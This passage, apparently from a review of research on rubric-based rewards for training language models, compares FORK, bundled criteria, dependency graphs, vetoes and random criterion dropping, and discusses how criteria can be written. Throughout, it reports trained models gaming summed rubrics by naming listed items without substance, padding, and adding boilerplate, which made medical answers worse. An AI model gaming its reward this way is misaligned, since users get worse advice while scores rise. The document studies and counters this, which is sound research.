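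The judge may have added noise by setting the weights separately for each answer, taking into account what that answer did. Suppose two answers each earn 6 of 20 points for content and both obey a single prohibition. If the judge raises the prohibition's weight to 10 for one answer and 6 for the other, and these weights are used in the standard formula, the rewards are 16/30 (0.53) and 12/26 (0.46). GRPO would then favour one of two equally good answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also observes that an answer can offset a deduction within a sum by adding more content.

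The two universal criteria concern the right faults, so their failure on the medical test set is more surprising. They probably failed because each is all or nothing. An answer of 8,000 characters fails the correctness criterion whether it contains one false claim or ten. If all sixteen answers in a group fail, the criterion doesn't help to compare them, and the model gets no credit for removing nine of ten errors. The criterion would be equally unhelpful if a lenient judge passed all sixteen. The two universal criteria were also only two of about 28, or 7 per cent of the points if they carried average weight.

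The generic check in the table supports this explanation. It applies nearly the same two criteria, necessity and correctness, to each sentence separately, so deleting one false sentence improves the score a little. With this check, the win rate rose to 44.0 per cent on the medical test set and 63.4 per cent on HealthBench. The comparison isn't perfect, because this method also combines precision with coverage differently and gives precision much more influence than two items have on a long list.

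Ryu and colleagues also tried writing new prohibitions for each answer. A model identified what was wrong with the sentences that had earned no credit and wrote criteria beginning "A unit should not", where a unit is roughly a sentence. For a question about what to do for a suspected stroke, one criterion might forbid explaining the types of stroke. Training with these criteria gave shorter answers than the standard reward, but won only about 14 per cent of comparisons. Since each answer had its own prohibitions, an answer could score well because the model had identified fewer of its faults. Fixing the criteria for each question before training did somewhat better, winning 20.7 and 32.6 per cent.

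### How the FORK reward works

FORK, Ryu and colleagues' own method, adds a measure of precision to coverage without adding any prohibition to the rubric. For each answer, it proceeds as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The judge marks the rubric as usual, which gives the coverage. For every criterion that the answer meets, it then identifies the sentences responsible. Each criterion has one credit to share equally among them, so if three sentences make the same point, each gets a third.
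3. The judge adds up each sentence's credits and sets a threshold for this answer, which must be above zero. A sentence at or above the threshold counts as necessary, unless it repeats an earlier one.
4. In a separate check, the judge decides whether each sentence is factually correct.
5. Precision is the number of sentences that are both necessary and correct, divided by the number of all sentences.

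The reward is an F-score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}$$

With $\beta=1$, coverage and precision count equally and the score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 would score 0.18, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. A vague answer that meets no criterion has zero coverage and scores zero, although it could score well under prohibitions alone.

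Under FORK with $\beta=1$, the trained model won 68.0 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model on the medical test set and 74.1 per cent on HealthBench. Answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under the standard reward, and coverage was only 3.2 points lower. With $\beta=1.25$, coverage matched the standard reward's 35.8 per cent. In science, where Ryu and colleagues used $\beta=1.25$, the win rate rose from 38.6 per cent under the standard reward to 61.5 per cent.

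The model also broke fewer of the prohibitions already in the rubrics. With $\beta=1.25$, it satisfied 42.9 per cent of absence-based criteria, compared with 40.4 per cent before training and 37.2 per cent under the standard reward. The universal criteria had lowered the figure to 34.0 per cent. Checking each sentence therefore enforced the existing prohibitions better than adding general ones to the list.

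The standard reward is a weak baseline here because it failed worse than in earlier experiments. In one published example, the model trained with it answers a question about an allergic cough, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts over several times. The untrained model is a more informative comparison. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers higher than the untrained model's on completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and safety (6.06 against 5.46), slightly lower on factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90), and clearly lower on conciseness (4.49 against 5.58). So FORK let the model add content without the usual loss of accuracy, but it did not make the model more accurate.

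Precision seems to matter more than the exact formula. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the F-score with a plain average, precision rose slightly, from 53.2 to 55.3 per cent, but coverage fell from 32.5 to 26.2 per cent. The F-score's harmonic mean mainly helps maintain coverage of the rubric. A simpler reward, based on whether the judge preferred the new answer as a whole to the untrained model's, came close to FORK's win rates (65.4 and 71.6 per cent), but its coverage was only 27.5 per cent.

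### Whether FORK leaves room for a better answer

FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it contributes to a listed criterion. Sentences that earn no credit still count in the denominator of its precision formula, so a correct and useful point that the rubric's author did not think of lowers precision. This follows from the formula. Ryu and colleagues did not test answers better than the rubric author's, and no one appears to have measured the effect.

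The database example shows how large it could be. Suppose the rubric is the inclusion rubric, each recommendation takes one sentence, and the judge accepts all the recommendations as correct except the padded answer's false tip about connections. With $\beta=1$, the scores are:

| Answer | Coverage alone | FORK |
|---|---|---|
| Author's four measures | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four measures and the false tip | 1.00 | 0.89 |
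| Four measures and the rewritten query | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Rewritten query and monitoring only | 0.20 | 0.29 |

FORK scores the padded answer below the author's, which coverage alone could not do. But it gives the same penalty to an answer that covers the whole list and adds a new idea, however good the idea is. Under coverage alone, that answer tied with the author's and so passed the no-penalty test. It fails that test under FORK, which therefore leaves less headroom for such answers than the reward it replaces.

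A few details of the method could soften or worsen this result. If every sentence shares the credit for a criterion about the whole answer, such as its tone, an unlisted point in a twenty-sentence answer would get 0.05 from each such criterion, which would rarely reach a threshold like the 0.25 in the judge's instructions. The correctness check could also work against new ideas, because only correct sentences count and the judge is told to mark a claim "uncertain" if it can't confirm it from reliable knowledge, such as a claim from a niche study. A treatment unfamiliar to the judge could thus fail both the threshold and the correctness check.

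The result also depends on the rubric. Under the combined rubric, the rewritten query satisfies "proposes a fix that meets the target", so that sentence would earn credit and FORK would count it as necessary. The method determines relevance from the criteria it receives, so narrower criteria lead it to count more of an answer as unnecessary.

The generic check avoids this restriction in principle. The judge is told to decide whether a good, concise answer to the question would have included the sentence, and such an answer might well include the rewritten query. But the judge still sees the rubric and may rely on it. Ryu and colleagues argue that FORK measures necessity more accurately, because they could delete about 40 per cent of the sentences in a sample of answers, starting with those FORK marked unnecessary, with almost no loss of coverage. That test favours FORK, because coverage counts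 only listed content and FORK defines necessity by the same list.

FORK's advantage over the generic check also depends on the instructions given to the rubric-free judge. With different instructions, FORK's win rates were 84.8 per cent on the medical test set and 88.6 per cent on HealthBench, compared with 84.6 and 87.3 per cent for the generic check. A method that doesn't use the list to decide what is necessary might therefore do almost as well as FORK. Both results come from a model with seven billion parameters, whose unlisted additions were probably more often padding than insight. A stronger model would more often have something worth adding, so FORK's rule would remove more of what made its answers better.

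## How much depends on the way the points are combined?

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed worse answers on what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up separate points, which lets a model that misses the most important advice make up the lost points with a few easy items. If addition is the problem, the rubric's author can keep the criteria and combine the points differently, but fixing omissions requires writing better criteria.

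The researchers therefore kept the criteria's wording fixed and changed how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, three times for each kind of reward, and scored the trained models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets. Its agreement with physicians on the second set was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65.

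When the points were combined in the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One of those criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

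### Which edits earned points before training

The researchers also looked for the incentive directly. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that resemble what trained models do, and recorded how each reward changed. The table shows the average change, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the sum and three alternatives described below.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Same criteria in bundles | Whole list scored at once | Full method |
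|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase doesn't change an answer's substance, so differences of about one point are probably noise. When the points were summed, only one edit had a larger effect: naming a listed item without using it raised the score by 7.3 points. Adding a risky test didn't lower the score, because no criterion forbade it, and deleting the key advice didn't lower it either. A model could therefore score higher by dropping the advice and naming one listed item.

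Deleting the key advice also had little effect under the alternative ways of combining points, which casts some doubt on the claim that these methods protect the decision that matters. The effect was likely small because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant bundle, so the deletion could not lower their score on it.

### Why a model goes for the cheap items

Suppose every weight is positive and the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected reward under a sum, and its rate of increase as the model gets better at that one criterion, are:

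$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The rate depends only on the criterion's weight, not on how hard the criterion is to meet or whether the rest of the answer is good. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water earn the same number of points if their weights are the same, but the reminder takes no clinical reasoning. A model that maximises expected reward will therefore meet the easy criteria first.

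Giving important criteria higher weights narrows this gap less than one might expect. One training rubric concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. The model earns 4.3 per cent of the reward (a weight of 10) for listing concrete warning signs for when to call for help, and 3 per cent (a weight of 7) for describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury.

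### Bundles that count only when complete

The full method, called ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five bundles before training. A bundle earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, where complying with a penalty criterion means avoiding the fault. If $B_k$ is the set of criteria in bundle $k$, $W_k$ their combined weight (ignoring minus signs) and $W$ the weight of the whole rubric, the reward is:

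$$R_{\text{bundles}}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_k\Bigl(W_k\prod_{i\in B_k}c_i\Bigr)$$

If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate of increase becomes:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{bundles}}]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in B_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

The gain from improving on one criterion now depends on how likely the model is to meet the rest of the bundle. In a bundle of four equally weighted criteria, if the model meets each of the other three 90 per cent of the time, improving on the fourth raises the expected score 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, times as much as it would if the points were added. If the model meets each of the other three only 30 per cent of the time, the same improvement raises the expected score about a ninth as much as it would if the points were added. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing unless the model is also likely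 to meet the others.

The language model also rewrites each bundle as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that fails the bundle regardless of what else the answer contains. For the car accident, the four bundles cover recognising the emergency (weight 59), the possible diagnoses (118), the expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency bundle fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The diagnoses still count for twice as much as the emergency because each bundle keeps the weights of its criteria, and the original rubric had more points for diagnoses.

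During training, the judge reads the paragraphs and gives one verdict per bundle, so no program multiplies separate marks. The formula describes what the judge should do, but the judge may be more lenient than it.

### What changing the sum recovered

The researchers compared the full method with simpler changes. In one, the judge received the original criteria word for word, sorted into the same bundles, and was told that all of them must hold. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues introduced this second option as "implicit aggregation", to avoid tuning the weights by hand.

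| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, improved weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
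| Full method without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Full method with a single bundle | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on fit | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Full method, plus one criterion on fit | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Bundling the same words recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Scoring the whole list at once recovered 10.7, as much as the full method. Coverage also rose both times, so adding up the points wasn't the best way to teach even the listed content. Shorter answers and better weights made no real difference, although the new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and removed all credit for formatting and duplicates. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, about as much as repeated runs of the full method varied, so the clauses seem to matter less than their place in the method suggests.

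The clearest evidence that the way points are combined matters comes from runs with a penalty for drifting from the untrained model. With a moderate penalty, summing the points gave appropriateness of 27.9 and coverage of 27.7, while the full method gave 48.0 and 30.5. With a strong penalty, both models stayed close to where they had started.

Still, most of the damage remained under every alternative. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to adding scores across bundles, which lets a model make up for failing one bundle by passing another. But the version with a single bundle has no bundle scores to add together, and its appropriateness was 36.9, the same as with several. The single-bundle version is a flawed test, because in about two thirds of its sets of sampled answers, every answer earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. Even so, the result suggests that the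 remaining damage has some other cause, and the content of the criteria is an obvious candidate.

For the last two rows of the table, the researchers added one fixed constraint criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to an ordinary sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost exactly as much as bundling did. Adding it to the full method gave the best result of any reward in the table. The two universal criteria that Ryu and colleagues tried had much less effect, perhaps because they carried about 7 per cent of the points, whereas this one would carry 20 per cent with four bundles.

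The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method, because it rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure success. This overlap is a fair reason for caution about the size of the gain. But the new criterion helped even though the points were still added up, so the wording of the criteria and the way the points are combined both matter.

Another comparison seems to show that the content of the rubrics was not the problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3. But picking the best of six answers optimizes for rubric score far less than 300 training steps do, and the model was imitating finished answers instead of searching for ways to earn points.

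The results also depend on the judge. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the untrained model at 33.7, the sum at 14.4, the verbatim bundles at 22.4 and the full method at 20.3. Under this judge, bundling still improved on the sum, but rewriting the criteria brought no further benefit. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the full method's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 per cent.

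### Why medicine suffered most

The researchers repeated the training in science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four fields, they used a different measure of appropriateness, based on whether an answer puts the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model and the effect of two edits on the summed reward before training.

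| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after the full method | Edit: name a listed item | Edit: add unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where many criteria can be met just by mentioning something. Criteria in science tend to require actual work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers, but appropriateness in science still fell by 11.2 points. Criteria that require work prevent empty mentions, but a model can still earn more reward by adding correct material that the reader then has to get through.

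Changing the arithmetic alone also had a limited effect when the criteria were substantive. In science, bundling the original words or scoring the whole list recovered at most 3.2 points, while the full method, which rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5, so the wording clearly accounted for part of the gain. The researchers suggest that a long string of demanding requirements overburdens the judge.

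Addition alone is least able to explain the results in writing, where the same kind of sum improved the answers by 16 points. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they suggest that models may integrate new material into a story but append it to medical advice. The rubrics also differ between fields. Science has about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other fields have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

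DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about whether the science answers got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in nearly every decided pair when it compared whole answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the extra completeness justified the length, even though it marked the same answers down for redundancy when it applied that criterion separately.

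### Credit that depends on other criteria

Some criteria only make sense if an answer has met others. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts are wrong. Similarly, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric. It then adjusts the judge's score $p_i$ for each criterion:

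$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The product runs over the criteria $j$ that criterion $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains when criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether criterion $i$ applies. The reward is still a weighted sum, but of the adjusted scores.

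GEAR raised the average score on medical, writing and legal benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. A graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse than a plain sum on HealthBench, so the gain depends on getting the dependencies right. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties, though they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were correct.

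Lv and colleagues also tested whether rewording the criteria could work as well as GEAR's new arithmetic. They wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and went back to a plain sum. This raised the average across the two models from 66.5 to 70.2, just over half the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

A strict version of the graph, which removed all credit whenever a prerequisite failed, scored below the plain sum for both models (64.0 and 64.1). This seems to conflict with the success of bundles. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of how well models follow detailed instructions, also found that a stricter reward worked better. A reward given only when every criterion was met led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the fraction met and 55.7 for an even mixture of the two.

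Two differences may explain the conflict. The first is how the judge's mistakes add up. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time on each of eight criteria, and its mistakes are independent, a program that requires all eight will accept a perfect answer only 43 per cent of the time. In the bundle experiments the judge gave a single verdict, so its mistakes could not accumulate this way. The second is the task. A user who sets five conditions wants all five met, and *AdvancedIF* notes that its benchmark also gives credit only for complete success. In a medical rubric with 30 criteria, few are conditions that the user set and wants met.

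### Vetoes

With a veto, the points are still added up, but certain failures reduce the total to zero. Yu and colleagues apply a veto to essential criteria, so optional extras can't make up for an essential failure. The reward also falls to zero if an answer only partly meets two essential criteria. In *V-Rubrics*, a listed fault cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion, but a missing or unreadable reply from the judge doesn't count as a violation.

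Training on the final answer alone gave an average score of 66.25 on general and knowledge benchmarks. Training on rubrics with this veto raised the average to 67.74, and awarding credit to the relevant part of each answer raised it to 68.04. Neither comparison isolates the veto, so it could have caused the whole gain, some of it, or none, or even lowered the scores. The questions also concern images and mostly have one right answer, so the result is a poor guide to open-ended advice.

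### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues changed which criteria counted at each training step but still added up the points. In medicine, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent, a smaller gain than the seven points in science. Dropping between 30 and 50 per cent worked best, and at 60 per cent the score fell below that of ordinary training. The best scores during training were nearly equal with and without dropping criteria (31.5 and 31.2 per cent), so the method mainly slows the later decline.

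Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one copy doesn't remove the requirement. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, the score rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and model size. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria on which sampled answers differed lowered the medical score to 27.0.

All the answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric at each step, so the comparison among them stays fair. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor $1-f$, and GRPO's division largely removes that change. What remains is noise in the lead, with variance:

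$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. The noise is greatest when an answer's lead rests on one heavily weighted criterion and smallest when the lead is spread across many. This may be why the method discourages answers that rely on a single trick, though Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

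### Equal weights with unequal influence

Even a plain sum doesn't give criteria the influence their weights suggest. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it, minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. For yes-or-no verdicts from the small model Mistral-7B, the gain averaged 0.71 and varied widely between criteria.

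This matters for constraints because they are often harder to judge. Suppose a judge passes "recommends caching" for 95 per cent of the answers that recommend it and 5 per cent of those that don't, a gain of 0.9. If the same judge passes "proposes a fix that meets the target" for 60 per cent of the answers that do and 40 per cent of those that don't, the gain is 0.2. Good answers then earn, on average, only 2 more of the 10 points in the combined database rubric than bad ones.

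Fan and colleagues found that rescaling every criterion to the same gain made rankings worse, partly because it also magnifies the judge's errors on hard criteria. Keeping the judge's degree of confidence put 75.3 per cent of the sets of answers in exactly the right order, compared with 31.4 per cent for yes-or-no verdicts, which produce many ties. The right order was based on the number of criteria each answer truly met, so the test can't show whether an answer that goes beyond the rubric would rank higher.

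### Which rules leave room for a better answer

None of these studies tested answers better than the rubric author's, so the rest of this comparison is reasoning from the formulas. To show the effect of bundling, the table adds to the database example an answer that gives the author's index, cache and monitoring but leaves out the read replicas. It meets the target for less money, so it is better than the author's. Each rubric appears twice, once with its points added up and once as a single bundle.

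| Answer | Inclusion, sum | Inclusion, bundle | Prohibition, sum | Prohibition, bundle | Combined, sum | Combined, bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Without replicas | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Rewrite | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Under the inclusion rubric, an answer that leaves out the replicas loses 2 points if the items are summed and all 10 if they are bundled. In general, an answer that omits an item loses that item's weight in a sum and the weight of the whole bundle otherwise. Bundling therefore never reduces the penalty for departing from the author's list, and usually increases it. The larger penalty is deserved if the omitted item was essential, but if the author was wrong to want it, the better answer loses several times the item's weight because of the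 author's mistake.

With prohibitions, by contrast, an answer that breaks none of them keeps full marks however they are bundled and whatever it recommends. Bundling increases the rewrite answer's lead over the author's from 2 points to 10. But it also makes a mistaken prohibition more harmful. If growing traffic made the replicas a wise purchase, an answer that recommended buying them would lose 10 points, instead of the 2 it would lose if the points were summed. Bundling also doesn't lower the vague answer's score unless the bundle includes a required property, as it does in the combined rubric.

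The combined bundle gives full marks only to the two answers that deserve them, but it gives the author's sound answer the same zero as the padded one. If no sampled answer passed, all would score zero and the model would learn nothing, which is the problem the researchers had with a single bundle.

In practice, bundles mix the two forms. The failure clauses for the car accident case include omitting a CT scan of either painful region and ending without a summary. Despite the word "fails", these are inclusion criteria. A doctor who judged that one scan was enough would lose all 36 points, out of 233, for the bundle of expected tests.

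A veto, like a bundle, leaves headroom when it enforces sound prohibitions and removes it when it enforces particular content. Dependency graphs can either reduce headroom or preserve it. GEAR can only lower the credit for a positive criterion, so a better answer that skips a listed prerequisite may lose credit for a later step that it got right. But GEAR also cancels penalties that don't apply. If a rubric deducts points for not saying when cached results expire, the rewrite answer, which recommends no cache, would lose those points under a plain sum but keep them under GEAR. The rewrite answer would benefit most from a rubric that accepts either a cache or a rewritten query, but Lv and colleagues note that their graphs don't cover such alternatives.

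Random omission leaves headroom almost unchanged. The author's answer meets every item on the inclusion list, so it also meets every item on any shortened version. Another answer can tie with it if the items it lacks are omitted, but can never beat it. An answer that covers the whole list and adds a new idea ties with the author's under bundles, vetoes, graphs and random omission, provided it breaks no prohibition or failure clause. FORK, by contrast, lowers such an answer's score.

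Scoring the whole list at once is the exception, because no formula limits the mark to the listed items. The edit tests suggest judges use this freedom. Adding a needless medical test to an answer lowered the score by 4.5 points under whole-list scoring although no criterion mentioned it, so the judge must have applied its own standard of good medicine. The same judge might reward a treatment the author never thought of, or it might treat the list as complete and mark the answer down for differing from it.

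## How can criteria be written so that a better answer scores higher?

Rubric authors get conflicting advice. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for training. They told it to write a criterion for every element of a perfect response, including its supporting reasoning, but warned that a rubric is bad if every criterion reads "the response mentions A", "the response mentions B". They also ruled out general criteria such as "the response must be accurate" as too vague. Each criterion had to contain everything the judge needs, so "mentions the capital city of Canada" should become "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". An author who follows all these instructions will still write mostly inclusion criteria, since naming the content is the easiest way to be specific.

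### What authors are told about mistakes, rigidity and intent

Tkachenko and colleagues' guide for their rubric-writing model also tells it to start with everything a perfect response would contain. Because a task has endless wrong answers, the guide then recommends prohibiting only the particular mistakes a model is likely to make. A later pruning step removes many of these prohibitions, as it did in the peanut allergy case, and a model proposes positive replacements. For example, "Does not fabricate data" becomes a requirement to compute with the values in the prompt. The step keeps safety prohibitions that the task needs, as well as those against common confusions between two things.

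These replacements stop vague answers from passing, but they can leave less room for answers better than the rubric author's. An answer might solve the problem and fabricate nothing, yet fail the new criterion because it doesn't include the required computation.

*PRBench* lets its finance and legal experts give a criterion any whole-number weight from −10 to 10 except zero. The mildest penalties are for irrelevant tangents and the heaviest are for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. One sample criterion penalises an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. This discourages padding, but the wording would also penalise an answer that mentioned Section 355 only to explain why the client can't use it. Changing the wording to "relies on Section 355" would be fairer, though the judge would then have to follow the argument instead of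 just spotting the reference.

Aich and colleagues warn against requirements that are too narrow. They call a rubric "Misaligned or Rigid" if it mandates one tool, method or format when others would work, assumes a jurisdiction or audience that the question doesn't specify, or marks down sensible caveats. In their example of a sound rubric, code that reads a spreadsheet file earns points for parsing it correctly and handling commas inside quotation marks, whichever software library it uses. A rubric should still enforce the user's own requirements, such as an exact data format.

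Models cannot yet find such defects reliably. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each version, or to say there was none. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

A different approach is to settle what the user wants before writing any criteria. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts read several model answers and then restate the request in their own words, including the reason behind it. The paper's example is a user who wants to improve their Spanish and, in the same message, fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the restated request would reward help at the user's level, while one based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

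Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with rubrics written this way. The share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent, and its score on *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark written by other people, rose from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent. They ran the training once and did not compare it with training on rubrics written from the literal request, so the restatement may have contributed little to the gain.

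### Four criteria rewritten

The table rewrites four inclusion criteria of different kinds: a method, a layout, one option among several, and a stock piece of advice.

| Original criterion | Form of the rewrite | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The plan uses trial and error, as people do when they learn a tool | Purpose | The plan has a way to find out how each tool really behaves and to correct the documentation where it is wrong |
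| The answer has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | Required property | A parent can find the usual age range without reading the whole answer |
| The answer tells the user to sit the friend upright | Accepted alternatives | The answer tells the user to sit the friend up if that eases breathing, lay him down with his legs raised, or put him in the recovery position if he is drowsy or vomiting |
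| The answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider | Prohibition | The answer does not encourage the user to start, stop or change a prescribed medicine without medical supervision |

The first criterion paraphrases one from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to write research plans. The task is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools, based on feedback from that use. A plan to learn from records of past use would satisfy the task but fail the original criterion, which requires a mention of trial and error. Stating the purpose instead lets that plan pass, but the judge then has to work out whether the records would reveal faults in the documentation, which is harder than finding a mention of trial and error. The rubric's author can make this easier by splitting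 the purpose into two checks that don't prescribe a method: whether the plan names a source of evidence about how the tools behave, and whether it explains how that evidence changes the documentation.

The second comes from the RubricHub rubric about nursemaid's elbow, under which a one-line reply with the right ages failed most of the criteria. That reply would meet the new version, and a model would no longer learn to add a heading. But judges may disagree about what a parent can easily find. Aich and colleagues would call the wording subjective unless the author adds a decision rule. The rule might count the age range as easy to find if it is in the first two sentences or under its own heading. Judges would then agree more often, but the criterion would again exclude a few good layouts.

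The third criterion is a deliberately narrow version of one from Tkachenko and colleagues' rubric for the friend with a peanut allergy. It would fail an answer that advised laying the friend down because he felt faint. Listing alternatives fixes this and barely complicates grading, since the judge still matches the answer against stated content. But the list includes only the alternatives the author knows. The published criterion is more open because it accepts any "appropriate" position and gives the three as examples. However, the judge in that study is given only the answer and one criterion, not the question, so it has to decide what is appropriate without knowing the friend's symptoms. Open-ended criteria work better if the judge can also read the question.

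The fourth targets the stock sentence about seeing a doctor. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained on content lists, safety disclaimers increased more than any other content. Under the prohibition, the sentence earns no points, and an answer to someone who doesn't need a doctor can leave it out. But a vague answer passes too, and the judge has to read the whole text to confirm that something is absent. Judges make mistakes with such criteria. In another of Tkachenko and colleagues' cases, a criterion forbade promoting brand names of the anaesthetic lidocaine. One answer only mentioned Xylocaine as another name for the drug, yet it failed the criterion in one of three gradings. The same answer also failed a criterion that applied only "if the response mentions essential medicine status", though it never mentioned that status.

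Mehta and colleagues check for such problems before training. The rubric's author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This exposed a problem with a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration", because the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation. Mehta and colleagues reworded the criterion to specify repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the answer.

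This procedure tests whether the judge understands a criterion, but not whether the criterion is fair. To test fairness, the author could add a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference and check that it doesn't lose points. This would apply the no-penalty test directly to one answer.

The rewrites mainly help with that weaker test, because the author's own best answer will usually meet them too.

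### Content that should stay mandatory

Some inclusion criteria should stay as they are. In the peanut allergy case, the rubric requires the answer to tell the user to call emergency services immediately. No better answer would leave this out. Replacing this requirement with "gives advice suited to the urgency" would only make it easier for the judge to pass an answer that suggested waiting.

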